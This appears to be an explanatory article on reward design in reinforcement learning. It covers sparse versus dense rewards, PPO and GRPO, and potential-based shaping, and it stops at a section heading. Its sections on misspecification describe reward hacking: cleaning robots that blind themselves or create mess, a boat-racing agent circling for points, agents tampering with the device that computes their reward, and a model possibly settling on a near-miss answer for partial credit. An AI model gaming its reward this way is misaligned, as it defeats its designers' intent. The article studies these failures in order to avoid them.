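# Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning: Dense and Sparse Rewards, Training Stability and Specification Gaming

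## What a reward function does and why choosing one is an alignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, a rule called the reward function scores what happened, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets higher scores. Choosing this rule is called reward design. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and, since about 2022, large language models. Whoever writes the reward function decides what the training aims at, so a mistake in the function can become a mistake in the agent's behaviour. A reward based only on whether the task succeeded is fairly easy to write correctly but may arrive too rarely for the agent to learn from. Scoring every step speeds learning but opens more ways to score well without doing the task.

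### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm has to fetch a key from a hook in the kitchen and hand it to a person at the front door. The robot's *state* at each moment consists of its position, the angles of its arm, the location of the key, and whether the gripper holds it. The robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward or closing the gripper, which leads to a new state. Its *policy*, the rule for choosing actions, assigns a probability to each available action in every state. After each action, the reward function returns a *reward*, a single number. In this example, the reward is 1 when the key reaches the person's hand and 0 at every other step, and an attempt ends on delivery or after 200 steps.

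Training aims to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an attempt. Later rewards usually count for less, and the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The return from step t onward is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a delivery on the 50th step is worth about 0.61 at the start of the attempt, and a delivery on the 100th step about 0.37. The faster robot scores higher even though the reward function contains no term for speed. With γ = 1 the two would tie, so choosing the discount factor is part of specifying the task.

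The *value* of a state is the average return the policy collects from that state onward. Let γ be 1, and suppose the robot is beside the hook with a policy that closes the gripper half the time and drives past half the time. Closing the gripper leads to a delivery in 50% of attempts, and driving past does in 10%, so the value of the state is 0.3. The *advantage* of an action is its average return minus the value of the state, which is +0.2 for closing the gripper and −0.2 for driving past. Advantages help with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. The robot receives the reward at the front door, but the advantages are large at the hook because the action there strongly affects the chance of delivery.

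*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same vocabulary applies to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), the policy is the model itself, and an attempt is one complete answer. The reward is typically zero until the answer ends. Developers commonly set γ to 1, which makes the return equal to the final score regardless of the answer's length.

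### How training turns rewards into behaviour

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent makes a batch of attempts, the algorithm estimates the advantage A of each action taken, and it then changes the policy's parameters in the direction

average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The first factor is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The second factor, the advantage, sets the size of that change and reverses it when the advantage is negative. Actions therefore become more probable if they preceded an above-average return and less probable otherwise. The early algorithm REINFORCE used the raw return instead of the advantage. This is correct on average but very noisy, because one lucky delivery raises the probability of every action in the attempt, including pointless detours.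 Subtracting an estimate of the state's value reduces the noise.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with another weakness. Several updates on the same batch of attempts often changed the policy so much that they wrecked it. Their method, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between an action's new probability and its probability when the agent collected the batch, and maximises the average of

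min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If closing the gripper had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, the objective improves until the probability reaches 0.6 and is flat after that. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same objective without any limit averaged −0.39, dragged down by one task on which training left the policy far worse than random.

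PPO also trains a value function, and for a language model this usually means a second network about as large as the first. It is hard to train well, because the reward comes only at the last token while the network must estimate a value at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematical language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to do without the second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in DeepSeek's case, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

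Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek scored the answers with a learned reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) instead describes a version in which a verifier, a program that checks the answer, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards give the update no direction.

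GRPO assigns an answer's advantage to every token in it, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A mistake in an answer that still ends correctly therefore receives the same advantage as the step that solved the problem. This is one reason to use process rewards, which score each step. PPO and GRPO dominate current language-model training, according to Yang and colleagues. In both, the designer's goals for the task affect training mainly through the reward.

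### Sparse, dense and shaping rewards

The reward of 1 on delivery is a *sparse reward*: it is zero at almost every step and typically positive only for success at the end. A *dense reward* gives informative feedback at many steps, or partial credit for partial success. For example, the robot might receive some reward for approaching the key and more for lifting it. When a designer adds rewards like these to the task's own reward to guide learning, they are called *shaping rewards*.

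How often a reward arrives is separate from whether it measures the right thing. If a machine's whole task is to keep a pole balanced, a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up is both dense and exact. A sparse reward can measure the wrong thing. If the key robot is rewarded once, when a sensor at the front door detects the key's tag, it can earn the full reward by flinging the key onto the doormat.

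Dense rewards can favour the wrong behaviour when small rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing the task. Suppose the robot still receives 1 for delivering the key, with γ = 1, but also receives 0.05 for every step on which the gripper is within ten centimetres of the hook. It reaches the hook at step 40 and needs 60 steps to carry the key to the door. If it takes the key and leaves at once, it gets little more than 1. If it stays beside the hook until the episode ends at step 200, it gets 160 × 0.05 = 8. Waiting and then delivering the key at the last moment is also worse than staying, because the robot gives up about 60 × 0.05 = 3 during the trip to gain 1. The best policy under this reward therefore never delivers the key, even though each reward looks sensible by itself.

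In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against rewarding intermediate steps. They write that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". On this view, a chess program should be rewarded for winning but not for capturing pieces, because it may otherwise learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

Designers seldom follow the maxim. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, a reward that exactly matches the true measure of success is often sparse and hard to learn from, so designers replace it with a dense one and adjust it until training works. Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. They also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own maxim with Dyna-Q+, an agent that receives a bonus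 for exploring.

The tinkering often fails. Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the goal was to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from that goal. They tended to rate how good each situation and action was in isolation, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. The same mistake produced the robot that waits beside its hook. The sample was small, but the participants were specialists and the task was far simpler than most that people would want to train an agent to do.

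Sparse rewards slow learning, and they can also give a language model the full reward for a right answer reached through bad reasoning. Yang and colleagues still consider sparse rewards harder to exploit, because each shaping term a designer adds is another thing the policy can learn to exploit.

### The written reward and the intended task

The *true objective* is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. For the key robot, it presumably includes leaving the kitchen undamaged and the cat unhurt. A *proxy reward* is the reward used in training when it differs from the true objective, and *misspecification* is the mismatch between the two. Misspecification can lead to *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward as written without achieving what the designer intended.

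*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is an influential early statement of the problem. It describes a formal objective as an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent, and reward hacking as a solution that is literally valid but defeats that intent. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new messes. The paper distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects, as when the robot knocks over a vase because nothing in the reward concerns vases. Both failures come from a wrong objective, so perfect learning and unlimited data would not remove them.

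Amodei and colleagues listed six ways in which reward hacking can arise:

- **Partially observed goals.** The robot perceives the office through imperfect sensors, so the designer ends up rewarding what the sensors register.
- **Complicated systems.** The more complex the agent and its available strategies, the likelier it is that some bug affects the reward.
- **Abstract rewards.** A reward that depends on a concept such as "tidy" may need a neural network to recognise it, and unusual inputs can fool neural networks.
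- **Goodhart's law.** A measure that tracks success in ordinary conditions can stop doing so under strong optimisation. Bleach consumption may rise with cleaning, until the robot earns more by pouring bleach down the drain.
- **Feedback loops.** An advertising system that shows popular adverts in larger type makes them more popular still, and a brief burst of clicks turns into permanent dominance.
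- **Environmental embedding.** Some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough reach could tamper with it.

Amodei and colleagues argued that these mistakes have general causes that make the right objective hard to choose. They therefore rejected the view that the mistakes are unrelated and that designers need only write each reward more carefully. They conceded that ordinary testing could often catch and repair the fault in the simple systems of 2016. The grid-world study supports their view, since most of its experts made mistakes on a toy problem even though they had every opportunity to test.

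Reward design is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because training fits the agent to the written reward, and the designer's intention affects training only through that reward. An agent in a boat-racing game, for example, earned a high reward by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes such behaviour to the specification of the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The same ability to find unexpected solutions produced Move 37, which surprised human experts when DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. That surprise was welcome because AlphaGo's reward matched what its designers wanted.

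Better algorithms do not correct a misspecified reward and can make its effects worse. A weak algorithm may miss the loophole in a slightly wrong reward and settle on something close to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds the loophole and uses it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that specifying the task correctly can matter more as reinforcement learning improves.

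## Why sparse rewards are slow to learn from and dense rewards are faster

An agent with a sparse reward faces two obstacles, exploration and credit assignment. Exploration comes first, because the agent has to reach the reward at least once before the reward can change its behaviour. A robot that drives around at random, for example, will almost never bring a key to the front door. Dense rewards can help with either obstacle. But the two obstacles grow at very different rates as tasks get longer, which explains much of the disagreement about whether dense rewards are necessary.

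### Finding a reward and knowing what earned it

A combination lock task separates the exploration problem from credit assignment. The agent makes n choices between left and right, a wrong choice ends the attempt, and the reward is 1 if all n choices are right and 0 otherwise. Random play opens the lock with probability 1/2ⁿ, or once in 1,024 attempts on average for n = 10 and about once in a million for n = 20. Until the first success every return is 0, so a policy-gradient method has no differences in reward to learn from. Credit assignment is trivial because a successful attempt contains only correct choices.

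Now suppose each correct choice earns a reward of its own. An agent can repeat the choices that have already paid and guess the next one. A wrong guess costs one attempt and reveals that the other option is right, so the agent needs n/2 + 1 attempts on average: 6 for n = 10 and 11 for n = 20. Practical algorithms change probabilities gradually and need many more attempts than this, but their cost also grows roughly in line with n, since they can master the first choice, then the second, and so on. (The agent could in principle get the same information from how long each attempt lasts. Policy-gradient methods ignore that information unless the designer puts it into the reward.)

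A panel of n switches isolates the credit assignment problem. The agent sets every switch, and a display then shows how many are correct. Almost every attempt earns some reward. But when 20 switches are set at random, one correct switch adds 1 to the score, while the other 19 make the score vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The number of attempts needed to detect one switch's effect despite this variation grows in proportion to n. With a light beside each correct switch, the agent could solve the panel after a single attempt.

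Without the step-by-step reward, the panel therefore takes roughly n times as much training, while the training needed for the lock grows exponentially with n. Most real tasks have some features of both.

### Groups of answers that all fail

For a language model, a hard mathematics problem with a reward only for the right answer behaves much like the lock. Under GRPO, a group teaches the model nothing if all its answers fail, and on hard problems most groups are like that. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.5% and writes groups of eight answers, the probability that a whole group fails is

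(1 − 0.005)⁸ ≈ 0.96

About 96% of the groups contain no success and produce no gradient from the reward. This share falls slowly as groups get larger, to 92% for groups of 16 and 73% for groups of 64. For a problem that the model solves half the time, only 0.4% of groups of eight fail entirely, and another 0.4% succeed entirely and also produce no gradient from the reward.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) instead proposes giving every correct answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then makes those answers less likely. On average, this raises the probability that at least one answer in a group is correct. The average update is still tiny when correct answers are very rare, because it depends on how much a change in the model's parameters would alter the probability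 of a correct answer, and it is zero when the success rate is exactly zero.

Failed groups can also harm training. Language-model training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and when the reward gives no direction, only this penalty changes the parameters. According to *VeriGate* (2026), this can cause drift, or even unlearning, on hard prompts. After a full pass of GRPO training, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-Instruct models still earned no reward on many prompts.

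### How a hint shrinks the search

The lock example suggests that dense rewards help by steering the agent away from places it doesn't need to search. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved a formal version of this idea. Their starting point was that even the best general-purpose exploration method must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. Designers seem to prefer shaping rewards because they know something about the task that makes most of those visits unnecessary.

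Gupta and colleagues represent this knowledge as a hint Ṽ, an approximation of the optimal value function V\*. For each state, V\* gives the return that the best policy would collect from there. A factor β, which is at least 1, measures the quality of the hint:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ β Ṽ(s) for every state s

With β = 1 the hint is perfect. With β = 2 the true value may be up to twice the hint.

Their algorithm modifies UCBVI, a standard optimistic exploration method that adds a bonus to each action's estimated value. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The modified version scales the bonus by the hint, so the agent explores unpromising places less. It also caps each state's estimated value at βṼ(s).

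Most of the reduction in exploration comes from the cap. Suppose an agent stands at a junction where the best route, to the right, is worth 0.8. Turning left gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with a hint of 0.3. With β = 2, the cap on that state's value is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Because the method is optimistic, the estimate for turning right stays at or above 0.8 with high probability, while the estimate for turning left falls towards 0.6 as its bonus shrinks. After a limited number of tries, the agent stops turning left and never explores the states it can reach only by that turn. With β = 3, the cap would be 0.9, which is above 0.8, so the agent could not use the hint to rule out the left turn.

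The states that remain after this pruning form the *effective state space*. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is at one end, an agent without hints explores nearly every state, and a good hint removes about half of them. Gupta and colleagues' theorem bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost over T attempts compared with the best policy. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of (effective states × actions × T), whereas the ordinary bound uses the full number of states. The regret from ruling out the other states grows only with the logarithm of T.

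Simulations in small mazes, with a reward only at the goal, agreed with the theory. The hints were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors. The gain was largest in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and one side is irrelevant. It was smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Increasing β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but a very large β slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

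These results make ordinary reward shaping look better than it is, for two reasons. First, the hint affects only the bonus and the cap. The agent still maximises the original reward, so a poor hint wastes time but doesn't change which policy is best. Designers usually add shaping terms to the reward itself and, as Gupta and colleagues note, rarely use the potential-based form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Second, the hint must already contain a lot of information. In the lock, the true value is 1 while every choice so far has been right and 0 after a mistake. Any hint that satisfies both inequalities must therefore be exactly 0 after every wrong choice, which reveals the combination.

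### Sparse and dense rewards on the same problem

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested both kinds of reward on one problem while varying how often the model succeeded before training. The problem, from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, is to count the pairs of integers (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

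The experiment used three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the unmodified model, one that the researchers had first fine-tuned on the correct answer, 117, and one that they had first fine-tuned to avoid it. The sparse reward was 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a second language model checked each attempt for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the pair counted twice. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with the later ones worth more to reduce the incentive to stop after the easy steps. An answer of 117 earned 1 outright, and 118, the result of not subtracting the pair counted twice, earned 0.6. Attempts lost 0.3 for repeating steps without making progress and 0.5 for failing to mark a final answer.

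The table gives the share of correct answers among 128 samples.

| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned on the answer | Unmodified | Fine-tuned against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Dense reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

The dense reward made a very large difference to the unmodified model and almost none to the model that already succeeded a quarter of the time. It raised the average reward of the model trained against the answer to about 0.6, but that model never answered correctly. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also exactly the reward for the near-miss answer 118, so the model may simply have learned to give that answer.

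Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that it almost never showed before. They present this as evidence against the popular view that reinforcement learning only makes a language model's existing successes more frequent. Their data support a narrower claim, because the unmodified model already solved the problem about once in 25 attempts, and the model that started at zero stayed at zero. The dense reward was also built by hand for a single problem, by people who knew the answer, the solution steps and the most likely mistake. Nobody could do that for the thousands of problems in an ordinary training set, so 92.2% is closer to a best case than to a typical result.

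A second experiment exposed a cost of dense rewards. The task was to produce one exact line from a film. The sparse reward paid only for the exact line, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward was based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate the model's output from the target:

reward = 1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

The small model Qwen3-1.7B produced the line in 0.48% of samples before training, close to the success rate in the GRPO calculation above. Sparse training raised this to 10.0% and dense training to 48.8%. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the same model until it produced the line 14% of the time, sparse training did better than dense training, reaching 98.7%. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the line exactly right. For example, the target text omits the apostrophe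 in "you're", and an output that includes it scores about 0.99 under the dense reward and 0 under the sparse one.

This suggests starting with the dense reward and finishing with the sparse one, as Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Their tasks were programming puzzles in an invented language, and the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of them in 128 tries each. Training with a reward for passing every test produced no progress. A reward equal to the share of tests passed gave quick progress for about 100 updates, then levelled off with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing all their tests. The researchers then switched a model warmed up on this partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates it still passed all the tests less than 1% of the time, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

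Sun and colleagues offer stronger evidence than the AIME experiment that dense rewards can improve a model beyond its starting abilities, because their model began with no observed successes on a whole family of problems. Partial credit made full solutions likely enough to appear in random samples, but with partial credit alone, the model still wrote programs that passed only some of the tests.

### When a final score is enough

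Learning in these experiments may have been slow because a final score contains too little information to learn from efficiently, or because the particular algorithms used it badly. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue for the second explanation. They consider offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of past attempts. Each attempt is labelled only with its total reward, and they ask how many more attempts the agent needs than if every step had its own label.

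The answer depends on a *coverage condition*, which requires the data to include the situations that a good policy would encounter. For a policy π, the coverage ratio is

C = the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of (how often π takes action a in state s) / (how often the data contain it)

On the switch panel, the best policy always chooses the right setting for a given switch, and random data contain that setting half the time, so the ratio C is 2 for any number of switches. For whole attempts, the ratio would be 2ⁿ, because a random attempt gets every switch right once in 2ⁿ tries. On the lock, even the step-by-step ratio is 2ⁿ, because random play reaches the last choice only by guessing all the earlier ones correctly.

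Jia and colleagues prove that the step-by-step ratio is what matters. Their method finds the step rewards that best explain the totals, uses them to label the data, and hands the result to any algorithm that expects step labels. When the method predicts a policy's return, its error is at most proportional to

√(H³ · C · log(number of candidate reward functions) / number of attempts)

where H is the number of steps and the true reward function must be among the candidates. The price of having only totals is thus polynomial in H, while earlier analyses depended on the ratio for whole attempts, which can be exponential in H. For 20 steps, H³ is 8,000 and 2²⁰ is about a million.

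The proof shows that the fitted rewards cannot often overrate one step and underrate another while still giving the right total. Different attempts pass through the same state with different beginnings and different endings. If the summed errors before that state varied a lot between attempts, the errors in any given ending could not cancel all of them, and the totals would fit badly. A good fit to the totals therefore means that, at states that appear often in the data, the summed error up to that point varies little between attempts.

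Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, gave a more exact result. Learning from totals instead of step labels increases the data needed by an extra factor of H, and no algorithm can avoid this increase. Jia and colleagues assume that the final score is the sum of the step rewards, as on the panel. Ren and Xie also found that if an attempt instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, an agent may need on the order of 2ᴴ attempts, even with good coverage. An example would be a panel whose display lights up only when all the switches are right.

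Language models are worse off than the panel because their state is the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same state. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, the step-by-step ratio then essentially becomes the ratio for whole answers. If a problem has one correct answer and the model writes it with probability 0.005, the ratio is 1/0.005 = 200. If the probability is one in a billion, the ratio is one billion. This fits the experiments of Clay and colleagues, in which sparse rewards worked well for models that already succeeded fairly often and failed for the rest.

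Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reached a similar conclusion for policy-gradient training of a simplified language model. When the model starts with good coverage, meaning a reasonable chance of writing the correct answer, outcome rewards are enough, and the number of answers to score scales inversely with that chance. On problems where the model does little better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. With a process reward that checks the answer after each token, it grows only linearly, as in the lock. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case in which good initial coverage deteriorates during training, even as the average reward rises.

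Agents that gather their own data must also decide what to try next while still unsure what earned their past scores. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) proved a positive and a negative result for this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. The positive result relies on *coverability*, which is low if some fixed dataset could cover every policy under consideration reasonably well. When coverability is low, an agent can explore using only final scores, and it needs only about H times as much data as the comparable method with step rewards. The offline method of fitting step rewards to the totals is not enough here, because an agent that explores according to the fit may never try the action that would reveal an error.

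The negative result comes from a problem with only two steps. The agent picks a direction from a large set, and one hidden direction is the best. The second step's reward falls steadily as the chosen direction gets closer to the hidden one. The first step's reward rises by exactly the same amount, plus a bonus for choosing the hidden direction. An agent that sees both rewards can use these changes to find the hidden direction, in a number of attempts that grows with the square of the number of dimensions d. If the agent sees only the total, the changes cancel, so every wrong direction has the same average score of 2/3 and only the right one scores higher. The agent then has to try the directions one at a time, and their number is exponential in d.

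This is consistent with the positive result, because no single dataset could cover so many directions well, which makes coverability very high. The agent can use a simple pattern in the step rewards to avoid most of the search, but it can't see that pattern in the final score. Final scores are nearly as good as step rewards when they are the sum of the step rewards and the data, or the agent's own exploration, can cover what matters. When success is rare or depends on everything going right at once, step rewards can save an exponential amount of work.

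### Step rewards computed from final scores

Jia and colleagues also proved that step rewards need not come from people. Take any policy μ, which may be a poor one, and use its advantages as the reward for each step. The best policy under this new reward is also the best under the original. The reason is an identity that holds for every policy π:

return of π − return of μ = the expected sum of μ's advantages along the attempts of π

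The return of μ is fixed, so maximising the sum on the right is the same as maximising the return of π. One can estimate the advantages by letting μ finish the task many times from each intermediate point and comparing the success rates before and after a step. The quality of the result depends on how accurate these estimates are across all the situations the new policy might reach.

Some methods for language models use a slightly different quantity, the *Q-value*, which is the expected return after taking an action and then following μ. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding steps by their Q-values can select the wrong policy. Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.6 at the first step and nothing at the second, while option B gives nothing at the first and 0.4 at the second. Option A is better, but its Q-values are 0.6 and 0, which sum to 0.6, while B's are 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 0.8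 because the later reward counts twice. Advantages avoid this by subtracting the value of the current state, so they count only the change in expected return that each step causes.

The theorem guarantees that advantages point in the right direction, but they may be too small to measure. On a lock with 20 choices, a policy that guesses at random has an advantage of about one in a million for the correct first choice. Estimating that advantage would take millions of attempts, as many as opening the lock by chance. The advantages become large only near the end of the combination, which the agent rarely reaches. A dense reward computed from a failing policy's outcomes is therefore nearly as sparse as the outcomes themselves.

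In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved. Two of the methods they tried use step-level advantages, one based on the model's own attempts and the other on those of a separate policy. The model learned nothing with either method, because no attempt succeeded and every advantage was therefore zero. The researchers then replaced the separate policy with models that solved 65% and 85% of the graphs. Between 50% and 60% of the steps now had a non-zero advantage, but the trained model still failed and often began repeating the same words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger policies were too different from the model they were meant to guide.

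All the methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at about 20% success. The model learned to solve the large graphs from outcome rewards alone once half of the training problems were changed to graphs with five branches of five nodes. But the easier problems had to require the same skill. With two-branch graphs in the mixture, the model often checked two branches and then answered, and with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list of connections.

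## Shaping rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal that pays 1 and ends the attempt. The discount factor is 0.99. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the goal. An agent that walks straight there collects five bonuses and the goal reward:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.49 + 0.96 = 1.45

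An agent that steps forward and back for ever collects a bonus on every second step:

0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 5.03

The best policy under this reward never reaches the goal, because the agent gets a bonus for each step forward but no penalty for stepping back. Real agents have fallen into similar loops.

The designer can fix this by giving each position a score, its *potential* Φ, equal to −0.1 times the distance to the goal. The potential is −0.5 at the start and 0 at the goal. After every step, the agent receives the discounted potential of its new position minus the potential of the old one. The first step forward now earns 0.99 × (−0.4) + 0.5 = 0.104, and the step back earns −0.095.

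Going forward and back still earns about 0.01 in shaping rewards each time, which adds up to 0.5 if repeated forever. Standing still earns 0.005 per step, which also adds up to 0.5, and walking straight to the goal earns the same total in shaping rewards. Since every policy gains the same amount from shaping, only the goal reward makes their returns differ. The total return is 1.46 for finishing, compared with 0.5 for never finishing.

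### The potential-based theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. A shaping reward F is *potential-based* if some function Φ of the state satisfies, for every move from a state s to a state s′,

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding such a reward to the task's own reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an attempt of T steps:

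[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the attempt never ends, the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the attempt ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it has no influence on where it starts.

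The same sum works from any later state. Shaping therefore lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, that this holds for the Q-values of any policy. A policy that comes within 0.01 of the best shaped return also comes within 0.01 of the best original return. Shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, so the best policy a neural network can represent stays the same, even if the network is too small to represent the best policy overall.

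Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward is not potential-based, adding it changes the best behaviour for some combination of environment and task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that this result concerns shaping rewards that must be safe in any environment. If every door in the corridor locked behind the agent, it could collect each bonus of 0.1 only once, and the bonus would do no harm. A designer who knows about the locks can therefore use the bonus safely. Without any knowledge of the environment, the only safe options are potential-based shaping and trivial changes such as doubling every reward. More changes are safe for any one given task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set.

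### Good potentials and good starting guesses

The theorem allows any potential, but some are far more useful than others. The ideal choice is the optimal value function V\*. The expected shaped reward for an action then becomes

expected value of [R + γV\*(s′)] − V\*(s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

where Q\* is the Q-value under the best policy. This difference is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the corridor, V\* is 0.961 at five steps from the goal and 0.970 at four. A step forward from the start earns 0.99 × 0.970 − 0.961 = 0, and a step back from the next position earns 0.99 × 0.961 − 0.970 ≈ −0.019. The agent need only look one step ahead, because a mistake costs something at once and no later reward can make up for it. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, proved this and concluded that V\* is the best possible potential for credit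 assignment.

The shaped reward in this case is the action's advantage under the best policy. If the potential is instead the value function of a weaker policy μ, the shaped reward is the action's advantage under μ. The theorem therefore also explains why the advantage-based step rewards of Jia and colleagues leave the best policy unchanged.

Designers have to approximate V\*, because anyone who already had it would not need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues did this for a grid world in which each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. An agent heading for the goal would cover about 0.8 squares per step on average, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A square eight moves from the goal had a potential of −10. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in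 order before going to the goal, and the potential also depended on how many it had collected. A potential for the key robot could likewise rise when the gripper takes the key and fall if the robot drops it.

A good potential resembles a good first guess at the value of each state, and for one family of algorithms the two are interchangeable. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the entry for the chosen action towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards, and the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. The errors that drive their updates are

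- with shaping: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
- with the changed starting table: r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression. If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same updates, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ(s). They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as the choice depends only on differences between Q-values. This is true of always taking the action with the highest Q-value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the softmax rule. For problems small enough for a table, Wiewiora recommends skipping the shaping rewards and starting the Q-values at the potential instead.

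*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state changes its estimates for others. Networks are also hard to initialise to chosen values, whereas adding a shaping reward takes one line of code.

### Conditions that practice breaks

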